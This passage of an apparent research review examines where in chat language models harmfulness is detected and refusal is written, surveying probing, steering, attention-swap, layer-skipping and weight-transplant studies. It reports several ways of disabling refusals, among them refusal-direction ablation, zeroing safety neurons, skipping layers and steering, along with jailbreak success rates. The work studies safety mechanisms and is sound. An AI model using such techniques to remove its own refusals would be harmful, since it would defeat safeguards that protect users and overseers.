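| *Prompted to Discriminate* | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B | shared pool of benign prompts | malicious and benign easiest to separate | – | about 0.67 |
| Hoffend | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (80) | same topic, no alarming words | cosine difference peaks | 75–77 | 0.95–0.97 |

The type of harmless prompt accounts for much of the pattern. All the results in the first third of the network come from comparisons with ordinary prompts, while all the results for look-alikes fall past the middle. The two pairs of rows from Balani and Panda are the most informative, because only the prompts differ within each pair. *Prompted to Discriminate* shows that harmless prompts that aren't matched to the harmful ones can also give a late result, so prompt choice isn't the only factor.

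However, the table mixes two measures of depth. Zhou and colleagues report the layer where accuracy first passes a threshold, while the look-alike studies report the layer where it is highest. A fair comparison would need the probe's accuracy on look-alikes at every layer, with the alarming words held out of training and a text-only classifier as the baseline. If the probe clearly beat that baseline by layer 5, early layers would encode more than vocabulary and style. If its advantage appeared only around layer 15, early layers could provide a warning but could not yet distinguish killing a person from killing a process.

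## How recognition is turned into refusal

A model can represent that "How do I kill a person?" is harmful and still answer it. To refuse, it also needs components that turn this information into a preference for words like "I can't". Researchers have looked for these components among single attention heads, directions in the residual stream, and whole attention and MLP updates. Most of their results fit a sequence in which attention supplies the information about harm, and later MLPs are mainly responsible for producing refusal words.

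### Detection heads and refusal heads

Chu and colleagues looked for attention heads at both ends of this path, using 51 of their one-word pairs, such as the requests to make a "bomb" and a "model". For each head, they measured how much attention the last token of the prompt pays to the word that differs:

$$D_{\ell,h} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[A^{\text{harmful}}_{\ell,h}(T,s) - A^{\text{harmless}}_{\ell,h}(T,s)\right]$$

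Here $T$ is the last position and $s$ is the position of the changed word. If a head gives "bomb" a weight of 0.30 and "model" a weight of 0.05, the pair adds 0.25 to the head's score. Chu and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads harmful detection heads and find them mainly in the early and middle layers.

For the refusal end of the path, they defined a refusal direction at each layer as the average difference between the states during the two answers to each pair. A refusal head is an attention head whose output points strongly along this direction while the model is refusing. They used the same criterion to identify "safety neurons", which are single MLP units. Since an MLP processes each position separately, these neurons can only use information that attention has already moved to their position.

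Attention weights alone can't show that a head matters for refusal, so a high detection score isn't enough. Chu and colleagues therefore zeroed the outputs of the top detection heads, up to 5% of all heads, and left the refusal heads in place. The refusal heads then contributed much less to the refusal direction, while zeroing the same number of random heads had little effect. Zeroing safety neurons, up to 3% of all neurons, reduced the refusal heads' contribution even more. The refusal heads thus seem to depend on both the detection heads and the safety neurons, although Llama-3-8B was an exception when the researchers swapped detection-head outputs between prompts.

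They also checked whether the detection heads respond to harm or just to unusual prompts. The table gives the heads' average contribution to the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt.

| Prompts | Llama 2 | Guanaco | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.065 | 0.112 | 0.276 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful (OR-Bench) | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.082 |
| Neutral requests | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.049 |
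| Difficult exam questions | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Maths problems | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.019 |

The signal is about three to four times stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones that sound harmful, so a reaction to alarming topics can't explain all of it. But every harmful request in this test came from AdvBench, and a probe can learn to recognise AdvBench's phrasing without any information about harm. The heads might partly respond to that phrasing too.

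### Harmfulness at the end of the question, refusal after it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that deleting the template tokens after the user's question made chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests. The question itself was unchanged, so part of the processing that leads to refusal apparently happens at those tokens.

They compared the model's states at two positions. For "How do I kill a person?", the first is the question mark and the second is the last marker of the template. At each position, they found one cluster for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. To tell harmfulness apart from the model's response, they then looked at cases where the model made mistakes, by answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones.

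At the end of the question, the model's states for the mistakes fell closer to the cluster that matched the questions' actual harmfulness, but at the end of the template they fell closer to the cluster that matched the model's response. If a model wrongly refused "How do I kill a process?", its state would therefore tend to resemble those for other harmless questions at the question mark and those for refused questions at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues also examined neighbouring positions and found the harmfulness pattern only at the last token of the question.

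Subtracting one cluster's centre from the other's gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is about 0.1. But steering a harmless request along either direction makes the model refuse, so an ordinary steering experiment can't show that they do different things.

For that reason, Zhao and colleagues devised a reply-inversion test. They placed a request, such as one for making a cake, inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that recognizes harm should then answer "Certainly", the opposite of how it normally begins a refusal. A direction that encodes harmfulness should therefore push the answer towards "Certainly", while one that only promotes refusal words should push it towards "No". The table shows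 the pattern.

| Request | Answer without steering | Intervention | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | add the refusal direction | No |

Since the answer in the second row was already "No", that row is weak evidence. The last row is much stronger evidence, because adding the refusal direction makes the model answer that a request to make a bomb could not cause harm. If that direction encoded harmfulness, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely.

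The test gives less evidence about what the refusal direction does encode. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a model that was really refusing would decline to answer rather than say "No". Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by bringing out words with a negative meaning. They expected mixed results if the prompt did not prescribe the two answers. The direction may therefore encode something closer to a preference for negative words than to refusal.

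Measuring harmfulness at the last token of the question can also mislead, because that token varies between prompts. A list of harmful requests might mostly end in a word and a list of harmless ones in a full stop. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed harm directions at this position in models from 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the instructions' final tokens explained how the instructions scored. After the researchers subtracted the average score for each final token, the remaining differences were still similar across models trained on the same data recipe, with a mean correlation of 0.74 for most recipes. The directions therefore captured more than the final token, but a study can't measure how much more without controlling for that token. Zhao and colleagues' clusters could have the same problem. Their reply-inversion test is less exposed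 to it, because a direction that encoded only a full stop would be unlikely to make a model classify baking a cake as harmful.

*HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separate directions. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that a linear direction separates harmful from harmless requests in base models, chat models and chat models deliberately modified to stop refusing. Removing refusal evidently doesn't erase the information about harm.

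This concerns positions in the prompt more than layers. Both positions come after the harmful words, so attention can bring information about those words to either position at any layer. The experiment with the refused pie is consistent with this, because the bracket that carried the refusal signal is one of the tokens after the question, and it already carried that signal at layer 9 of 32.

### One refusal direction or several

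The idea of a refusal direction comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. At each layer and each template token after the request, they computed the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. For each model, they kept the candidate direction that best controlled refusals. Removing this direction from the residual stream stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, a Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga, which it described as potentially dangerous.

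That explanation sounds as if the model had come to believe that yoga was harmful. Given the reply-inversion test, the model may instead have started to refuse and then given the kind of reason that usually follows a refusal. Arditi and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. It also can't show when a refusal forms, because they removed the direction from every layer and position at once.

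Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether one direction covers all refusals. They computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions with missing information and tasks that the model can't perform. In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions overlap but are clearly distinct.

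Steering along them nevertheless had very similar effects. In 31 of 33 combinations of model and direction, the steered model refused at least 85% of both harmful and harmless prompts. The refusals differed mainly in style, as some directions produced warnings about illegality and others produced short replies saying that the request made no sense. However, the models refused almost every prompt at these steering strengths, so differences in refusal rates between directions would be hard to detect. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had practically no effect on refusal rates in Qwen 7B.

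With the direction for safety refusals removed, models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in four categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories had a much broader effect, eliminating 70 to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small set of features that all categories share, plus many that belong to one or a few. A single direction can therefore control refusals even though several components of the model contribute to them.

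### Words that appear in the middle layers

None of these directions shows how a signal about harm becomes the first word of an answer. Zhou and colleagues looked for the intermediate steps by applying the logit lens to the last position of the prompt. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the lens produced meaningless words in the first few layers. Around layers 16 to 24 of 32 (relative depth 0.52 to 0.77), it began to produce positive words for normal requests and negative words for harmful ones. Later layers replaced these with the words that open an answer or a refusal.

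In the base version of the model, by contrast, the middle layers favoured the same formatting words, such as "answer", for both kinds of request. Zhou and colleagues concluded from this and their classifier results that safety training works through the negative words, which later layers refine into a refusal.

They also measured how uniform the middle-layer words are across harmful prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the five words the lens ranks highest at a given layer, then found the five most common words across all the lists. They calculated the share of prompts whose list contains each of these five words, and the consistency score is the average of the five shares. If the words appear in the lists of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 out of 100 prompts, the score is 0.70. The average score over eight middle layers was 0.81 for Llama-2-13b-chat and 0.25 for Vicuna-7b.

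Across seven chat models, higher consistency correlated with a lower success rate for jailbreaks (−0.81) and for plain harmful requests (−0.52). With only seven models, the second correlation could easily be chance. The first depends heavily on model family. All three Llama models had high consistency, and fewer than 5% of jailbreaks succeeded on them. The four Vicuna and Mistral models had lower consistency, and at least 48% succeeded. Any other difference in Llama's safety training could explain both its high consistency and its low jailbreak rate. The consistency score also measures only uniformity, so a model whose middle layers always produced "answer" would score as well as one whose middle layers always produced a negative word.

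### Which updates write the refusal

Weng and colleagues make this kind of reading more precise by assigning each change in the favoured words to a particular update. Their refusal evidence score, RES, compares the refusal words that a state supports with the compliance words. The refusal writing score of an update is the change in RES when the layer adds it:

$$\text{RWS}^A_\ell = \text{RES}(x^{\text{attn}}_\ell) - \text{RES}(x_\ell), \qquad \text{RWS}^M_\ell = \text{RES}(x_{\ell+1}) - \text{RES}(x^{\text{attn}}_\ell)$$

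The superscripts $A$ and $M$ stand for attention and MLP. Weng and colleagues then take the selective gap between harmful and harmless prompts:

$$\Delta\text{RWS}^U_\ell = \overline{\text{RWS}}^U_{\ell,\text{harmful}} - \overline{\text{RWS}}^U_{\ell,\text{harmless}}, \qquad U \in \{A, M\}$$

Suppose an MLP update moves the score from −1 to +2 on a harmful prompt and raises it by 0.5 on a harmless one. Its writing scores are 3 and 0.5, so its selective gap is 2.5. The scores are log odds, so the update multiplies the odds of a refusal word over a compliance word by about 20 on the harmful prompt and 1.6 on the harmless one.

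Every prompt starts from the same embedding at the last template token, so the selective gaps of all the attention and MLP updates add up exactly to the final difference in RES between harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gaps sum to −0.05 for attention and 12.32 for the MLPs. In Qwen3-8B, the sums are −1.94 and 16.73. By this accounting, the MLPs supply the entire preference for refusal words.

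The study applied these measures to 18 pairs of base and instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The prompts were 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar sentence structures, taken from JailbreakBench. The study trained its probes on 70 pairs and tested them on the other 30. In all 18 instruct models, MLP updates wrote more selective refusal than attention updates.

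By contrast, probes read harmfulness better from attention updates than from MLP updates in all 36 models, averaged over the layers. The advantage was largest in the early layers. Adding an attention update to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, again mostly in early layers. Adding an MLP update barely changed the separation or slightly reduced it, perhaps because the stream already contained the same information.

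In eight chat models, Weng and colleagues found that probes on attention updates work best after the first third of the layers. The best layers start at a relative depth of 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and later in the other seven models. In early layers, attention updates are already much more informative than MLP updates, but their signal is still growing.

This account can be consistent with Chu and colleagues' refusal heads, even though heads are part of attention, because the two studies measure different things. Chu and colleagues measure movement along a direction that separates refusals from ordinary answers, averaged over the whole response, while Weng and colleagues measure support for particular opening words at a single position. A head can push the state in a direction that later MLPs convert into "I can't" without directly making those words more likely.

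### How far the word lists can be trusted

The refusal words in Weng and colleagues' main list include "I", "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and the compliance words include "Sure", "Here", "To" and "Step". Some of these are ambiguous, because "I" also begins "I'd be happy to help" and "To" could begin "To be clear, I won't do that".

The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with three other pairs of lists on three chat models. One pair followed Arditi and colleagues in using "I" as the refusal word. The other two contained words typical of each model's own refusals and answers, taken from separate prompts. The MLPs still wrote more refusal than attention in 11 of 12 combinations of model and list. The exception was Qwen3-8B with the longer list of its own words, where attention wrote slightly more, at 7.73 against 7.16.

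Even with different words, the score still depends on the logit lens, which tends to detect refusal late. The lens also normalises the state before reading out the words, so a large update unrelated to refusal can lower the score by making the existing refusal signal a smaller part of the state.

### What post-training changes

Post-training did not systematically make harmfulness more readable in these models. Averaged across layers, probes did about as well on the base models' updates as on the instruct models'. Where the gap between attention and MLPs widened, it was mainly because MLP updates became less readable. The similar probe results agree with the evidence from look-alike prompts that base models already represent a difference between safe and unsafe requests.

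Refusal writing changed much more. The net selective writing of the MLPs rose in all 18 pairs, while that of attention rose in 12.

| Median across models | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of layers | 23.01% | 63.86% |
| Negative MLP writing per unit of positive | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Negative attention writing per unit of positive | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| MLP writing compared with random word lists | 1.10 | 4.20 |
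| Attention writing compared with random word lists | 0.77 | 1.63 |

In the base models, the last quarter of the layers supplies about a quarter of the MLPs' positive contributions to refusal, as expected if they were spread evenly. The logit lens therefore doesn't by itself make these contributions appear late. After post-training, the MLPs' contributions also cancel each other out much less, and the MLPs promote refusal words about four times as strongly as random words. Attention still removes more refusal evidence than it adds.

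The shift towards the last layers is the least certain of these results because only the instruct models received a chat template. To remove this difference, Weng and colleagues gave both models in each of six pairs the same plain text, with the request followed by "Assistant response:", and measured them at the final colon.

| Model | Net MLP writing, base | Net MLP writing, instruct | Last-quarter share, base | Last-quarter share, instruct | Depth of strongest writing, instruct |
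|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% | 0.89 |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% | 0.62 |

Net writing still rose in every pair, but the last-quarter share rose in only two of the six. Post-training therefore reliably strengthens refusal writing, but how much of that writing happens in the last layers depends partly on the chat format. However, plain text is an unusual input for an instruct model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, net MLP writing was 6.2 with the plain text and 12.3 with the chat template, which fits Zhao and colleagues' observation that models refuse less when the template tokens after the question are missing.

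Even with the plain text, writing in the instruct models peaks between 58% and 89% of the way through the layers. Three of the six peaks are in the middle third and three are in the late third.

Two other lines of work suggest that post-training builds on something pretraining has already produced. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* takes directions from successive training snapshots of a model and uses them to steer the finished instruct version. Directions from late in pretraining had the expected effect, but only modestly, and those from any stage of post-training worked much better. According to Joad and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that base models already refuse a substantial share of requests and that refusal directions from instruct models also work in base models.

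### Does the refusal depend on what attention supplies?

The writing scores show where refusal words gain support, but not whether the MLPs act on information from attention. The mediation test examines this by swapping attention updates between a harmful prompt and its harmless partner, then restoring some later updates.

In the most careful version, Weng and colleagues used 50 pairs of prompts to choose the layers and another 50 to measure the effects. They restored either the MLP updates or the attention updates in the same later layers, so any difference between the two could not be due to depth. The last two columns show how much of the shift in refusal evidence each restoration removed.

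| Model | Attention swapped in layers (relative depth) | Updates restored in layers (relative depth) | Removed by restoring MLPs | Removed by restoring attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10–17 (0.32–0.55) | 22–23 (0.71–0.74) | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16–19 (0.46–0.54) | 20–23 (0.57–0.66) | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 24–28 (0.51–0.60) | 32–35 (0.68–0.74) | 82.8% | 19.2% |

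Most of the effect of the swapped attention passed through the later MLPs in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, but only about a quarter did in Llama-3.1-8B. The negative numbers mean that restoring attention made the shift larger, so later attention had been counteracting the swap, much as other components compensate in studies of self-repair.

Many later MLP layers seem to contribute to writing the refusal, including some outside the chosen set. In a related experiment with 100 pairs, the researchers compared the chosen layers with an equal number of randomly selected later MLP layers. When they moved harmful attention into harmless runs, the chosen layers removed 65% of the effect in Qwen3-8B and the random ones removed 30%. In Gemma-4-12B, the figures were 82% and 74%, although one layer belonged to both sets.

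The swaps also changed how often some of the models refused. Gemma-4-12B normally refused 14 of the 100 harmless requests. With attention updates from harmful requests it refused 58, and restoring the MLPs brought the number back to 16. Qwen3-8B refused 11 normally, 39 after the swap and 14 after the MLPs were restored. Qwen3.5-9B, however, refused 29 both before and after the swap, and restoring the MLPs removed at most 19% of the shift in refusal evidence. The route from attention to the MLPs is therefore well supported in only some of the models.

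Nearly all of the attention layers swapped in these experiments are in the middle third of the network, so the experiments also provide less evidence about early layers than the phrase "early attention" might suggest. Weng and colleagues also swapped the attention update of one layer at a time, across 21 model configurations, and the effect on the final score became more visible in the middle and later layers. Attention's advantage over the MLPs in reading harmfulness is greatest early on, but the attention updates that clearly affect refusal come later.

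The early layers could still matter despite this result, because all the swaps took place at the position where the answer begins, and the harmful words remained in the prompt. If an early attention update at that position doesn't bring in the information, a later layer can still read it from the positions of "kill" and "person", where the early layers may already have combined the two words into a representation of something more dangerous than either word alone.

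## Whether the early signal settles the answer

Experimenters can test whether the early layers settle a model's answer by altering only what comes after them. They can also study jailbreaks and over-refusals, where an unaltered model gives the wrong response, and check whether its recognition of harm was wrong too.

### Skipping later layers

Some models save computation by skipping layers for tokens that seem to need less processing. Li and Harris (2026) found in *SafeDepth* that this weakens refusals of harmful requests. They tested two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct: FlexiDepth, which can skip whole layers in the upper half of the network, and DiffSkip, which can skip MLPs. On WildJailbreak, which includes many disguised harmful requests, the original model gave harmful responses to 8.3% of prompts, compared with 41.7% for FlexiDepth and 31.3% for DiffSkip. Both versions also refused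 12.0% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 4.4% for the original model, so skipping did not simply make the model more compliant.

FlexiDepth is a useful test case because it runs the first 16 of its 32 layers on every token. For a given prompt, the states through layer 16 are the same whichever later layers it skips, so any difference in the response must arise after layer 16. Li and Harris made the model run the layers it would normally skip while it processed the prompt, while it generated the answer, or during both.

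| Skipped layers restored | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Refusals of safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 41.7% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| while reading the prompt | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| while writing the answer | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

Restoring the layers for the prompt brought back most of the lost safety, but it also raised the refusal rate on safe prompts to 27.6%. That rate fell to 7.2% when the model used all its layers for the answer as well. The model processed the prompt identically in both cases, so for about a fifth of these safe prompts, the response still depended on computation after the prompt.

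Li and Harris next restored one layer at a time while the model read the prompt. Without restoration, the model responded harmfully to 50.0% of the WildJailbreak prompts in this test. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 (relative depth 0.55 and 0.61) cut that rate to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 cut it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 had no effect. Each restoration adds one layer of computation, so the amount of computation can't explain the difference. However, all four rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the sample may have been as small as 32 prompts. In that case, restoring the best single layer prevented nine harmful responses.

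A linear probe at the last token of the prompt could already detect harmfulness before these layers, with an AUC of 0.946 at layer 16. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 got harmful answers despite having a positive "danger margin" at layer 20, meaning that they fell on the harmful side of the probe's boundary. But a positive margin can be much smaller than the margin of a typical refused request, so some of these 62 prompts may have produced a weakened signal that does not normally lead to refusal.

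In the clearest cases, skipping one later layer changed whether the model refused. One prompt asked the model to release a fake news report about a government disaster, and the probe at layer 16 gave it a margin of +7.79. The model refused when it ran layer 21 but wrote the report when it skipped that layer. Another prompt, with a margin of +8.43, asked for an exposé based on unverified claims, and the model went from refusing to complying when it skipped layer 20. The state at layer 16 was the same in both runs of each prompt, so it did not settle the answer.

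Such reversals were rare. Counting only cases where two automated judges agreed, Li and Harris found six refusals that turned into harmful answers when the model skipped one later layer, and one harmful answer that turned into a refusal when the model ran a missing layer. Another 170 refusals did not change, so skipping a layer reversed about 3% of the refusals tested. Removing a single layer can't show whether the earlier layers had settled the other 97% or the remaining later layers made up for the missing one.

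Li and Harris also transferred a state between prompts, as in the experiment with the refused pie. They took the layer-16 state at the end of a request for a tutorial on exploiting authentication vulnerabilities and inserted it into a request for a tutorial on finding and repairing them. The model first said it was "not capable of providing tutorials" and then outlined how developers could repair the vulnerabilities. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. In this one example, the state halfway up the network was enough to produce something like a refusal, but not to stop the model from helping.

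### From altered models to intact ones

An ordinary model runs every layer, but FlexiDepth skips some, so the layers after a skipped one receive states unlike those they received in their original training. This mismatch may cause some of the harmful answers. The reversals show that some refusals depend on layer 20 or 21. That alone doesn't refute the claim about early layers, because skipping a layer may just prevent an early judgment from affecting the output.

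The attention swaps by Weng and colleagues come closer to normal operation because they keep all of the model's layers and use updates it produced on real prompts. The swaps also worked from harmless to harmful requests. When the researchers inserted attention updates from matching harmless requests at layers 25 to 28 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B, the number of harmful requests the model answered rose from 4 to 22 out of 100. Restoring the original MLP updates a few layers later brought it back down to 5. The model had processed the harmful requests normally up to layer 25, so the first half of the network had not settled the answer for at least 18 of them.

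The effect was smaller in other models. The number of harmful requests answered rose from 7 to 16 in Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, and stayed at 2 in Qwen3.5-9B. Even these experiments mix two prompts in a way that no real request would, so they show that later processing can change the outcome, but they don't show how often it does.

### Neurons and layers that point early

Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, compared interventions at different depths of Llama 2 7B to find out where refusals are most vulnerable. The model refused all of their AdvBench prompts before any intervention. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier on the model's activations for AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. They called a neuron safety-critical if the classifier gave it an unusually large weight, and then set all such neurons to zero. In a separate test, they steered the states towards the average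 for harmless prompts by adding a vector half as long as the state.

| Layers changed | Relative depth | Harmful answers after zeroing neurons | Harmful answers after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 0.03–0.23 | 10.8% | 66.8% |
| 12–18 | 0.35–0.55 | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| 22–28 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.4% | 54.8% |
| all | 0–1 | 46.8% | 92.8% |

The neuron results correspond to 54, 40 and 2 harmful answers out of 500 prompts for the early, middle and late groups. The late neurons clearly matter least, but the gap between the early and middle groups could be due to chance.

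Zeroing neurons measures how much refusal depends on them, but it tends to make early layers look more important. A change at layer 5 alters the input to 27 later layers, while a change at layer 28 affects only four. A classifier can also separate AdvBench from Alpaca by phrasing alone, so some of the neurons selected as "safety-critical" may respond to the style of the requests.

The steering results vary less with depth. Steering only layers 22 to 28 produced harmful answers to more than half of the requests, so the model could still switch to a coherent harmful answer more than two thirds of the way through its layers. But the steering vector was half as long as the state, which is a very large change, and later layers may never receive anything like it in normal use.

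Zhao, Li and Sun also removed runs of consecutive layers and reported harmful answers on 92.8% of the prompts. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of the many removals they tried produced a harmful answer, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of removing any one set of layers. If 50 removals each had an independent 5% chance of working, about 92% of prompts would count as successes.

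The breakdown by layer is more informative. For about 76% of the prompts, a successful removal included layer 2. The share fell sharply between layers 3 and 5 and was close to zero beyond layer 13. The model could still write harmful answers after these removals, so they did not simply destroy its ability to use language. This is good evidence that refusal in Llama 2 7B depends on something the first few layers compute. But refusal could also depend on later layers, such as layer 20, so the result doesn't show that the early layers settle the outcome.

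### A mediation study that points late

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used pairs of prompts such as requests for a tutorial on making a "bomb" and a "book". They ran both prompts, then ran the harmful one again with the activations of one component $M$ taken from the harmless run. They measured the component's indirect effect on the probabilities of the next token:

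$$\text{IE}(M) = \lVert P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}}\rVert_1 - \lVert P_{\text{patched}}(M) - P_{\text{harmless}}\rVert_1$$

Suppose the harmful run gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and the harmless run reverses these numbers. The distance between the two runs is 1.6. If the patched run gives 0.6 and 0.4, its distance from the harmless run is 1.0, so the indirect effect is 0.6. A negative effect means the patch moved the probabilities further from those of the harmless run.

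In six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the effect of patching a whole layer was close to zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last one. Late-layer MLPs also had a positive effect (about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), while most attention updates had almost none. Ganguli and Moraffah concluded that late MLPs generate the harmful content along with a signal about its harmfulness, and that the last layer then determines whether the model refuses.

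The whole-layer test cannot have been run as Ganguli and Moraffah describe it, with all the hidden states at a layer replaced by those from the harmless run. Every layer above would then compute exactly what it computed in the harmless run, so the final probabilities would be identical to the harmless ones and the indirect effect would take its largest possible value at every layer, including the last. Effects near or below zero would be impossible. The experiment must have replaced something narrower, perhaps only the layer's own update or the state at some positions, and the meaning of the results depends on what was replaced.

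Ganguli and Moraffah's case study raises further doubts. For the "bomb" and "book" prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the largest reported effect was 0.26, at layer 22 of 28. The patch changed the most likely next token in the harmful run from "calor" to "shelter". They interpret such changes as the model bypassing its safety guardrails, but neither word begins a refusal or a tutorial. The overall pattern also appeared in base models, which have had no safety training. The measure covers the whole vocabulary, so it may mostly reflect changes of topic.

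Measuring the next token also favours late layers, because a late MLP update feeds almost directly into the output, whereas many layers can still correct or overwrite an early change. Weng and colleagues' writing scores, which track particular words, are better evidence that late MLPs promote refusal.

### Transplanted weights

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then counted how many refusals came back. They tested two pairs of models, RealSafe-R1-7B with the DeepSeek model it was built from (28 layers) and a safety-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with its base model (32 layers). They used only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered, so copying every weight would restore all the refusals.

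In both pairs, copying MLP weights restored far more refusals than copying attention weights did. On 100 harmful prompts with the RealSafe pair, copying all the MLPs restored 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights restored 8. Copying the MLPs also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, which were chosen because the safety-trained model over-refused them.

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added one block at a time, each time choosing the one that restored the most refusals. They ran this search on three sets of prompts for each pair, and all six searches chose layers 8 to 11 first. They describe these layers as the middle of the network. The block's relative depth is 0.30 to 0.41 in the RealSafe model and 0.26 to 0.35 in the Llama model, so it straddles the boundary between early and middle. It also lies inside the band that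 Li, Yao and colleagues found in an earlier Llama model by scaling weights.

The agreement among the six searches is weaker than it sounds. On one set of prompts, no single block restored any refusals in the Llama model, and five of the seven blocks in the RealSafe model tied at 3 out of 30. Zong and colleagues broke ties by counting other safe answers. In the 100-prompt check, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals on their own, only slightly more than the 11 restored by layers 20 to 23.

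Larger transplants gave different results for the two pairs. In the RealSafe check, copying both attention and MLP weights restored 24 refusals for the first half of the network and 44 for the second. In the Llama model, copying the first half restored 18 of 30 refusals on one set of prompts and 10 of 30 on another, while copying the second half restored none on either. The location of the weights that restore refusals may therefore depend on how a developer trained the model or which model they started with.

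A transplant shows which trained weights can make an otherwise untrained model refuse, but not which layers detect harm or determine the answer when the model processes a prompt. Base models already represent some difference between safe and unsafe requests, so the new weights at layers 8 to 11 could just strengthen that signal enough for the original later layers to produce a refusal.

The early, middle and late results therefore conflict less than their labels suggest. In the same model, a refusal could depend on features computed at layer 2, on weights that safety training changed around layer 10, and on refusal words that gain most of their support after layer 20.

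### Several layers can support the same refusal

In the experiment on neurons in Llama 2 7B, the researchers disabled the selected neurons in three groups of layers, one group at a time, and the model gave harmful answers to 10.8%, 8.0% and 0.4% of the prompts. These rates add up to 19.2%, far less than the 46.8% when the selected neurons in all layers were disabled together. Part of the gap comes from 11 layers that belonged to none of the groups. The rest suggests that neurons in one part of the network can maintain a refusal when those in another part are disabled. Even with all the selected neurons disabled, more than half of the prompts did not produce a harmful answer.

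The transplants also show that a block's contribution depends on which others are present, so no single ranking of layers will hold in every setting. In five of the six searches, adding another block of safety-trained weights reduced refusals at least once. On one set of 30 prompts, the Llama model refused 8 with six blocks and only 4 with seven. In the 100-prompt check, six blocks restored 64 refusals and all seven restored 61.

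Later layers may together determine the outcome even though 170 refusals survived when Li and Harris changed one layer. If several later layers can each support a refusal, removing one will usually have little effect. A stronger test would remove or replace many later layers at once while preserving the model's other abilities, which is difficult because those layers also produce ordinary answers.

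### Answers taken from intermediate layers

*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model starts its answer before the later layers have acted. The tests used the 40-layer Llama 2 13B chat model and 100 AdvBench requests that another model had reworded to sound less harmful. The rewording made about a tenth of the requests harmless. When run normally, the chat model started to answer, or showed willingness to, in 39% of cases.

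The researchers then took the state at the end of the prompt from an intermediate layer and passed it straight to the end of the network to produce the first token. No single layer made much difference overall. The best, layer 25 (relative depth 0.64), gave a response rate of 40%. But the model answered different requests depending on the layer used, and 55% of the requests got an answer from at least one layer above 13. Ghandeharioun and colleagues concluded that harmful content can remain in the hidden states of a model that answers safely, and that safeguards in different layers stop different requests.

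If a model normally refuses but answers from its state at layer 25, that state had not yet committed it to refusing, and the skipped layers would have added the refusal. This is evidence against the idea that recognition in the first third of the layers determines the answer. However, the layers behind the 55% figure start at a relative depth of 0.38, so the study provides little evidence about the first third itself.

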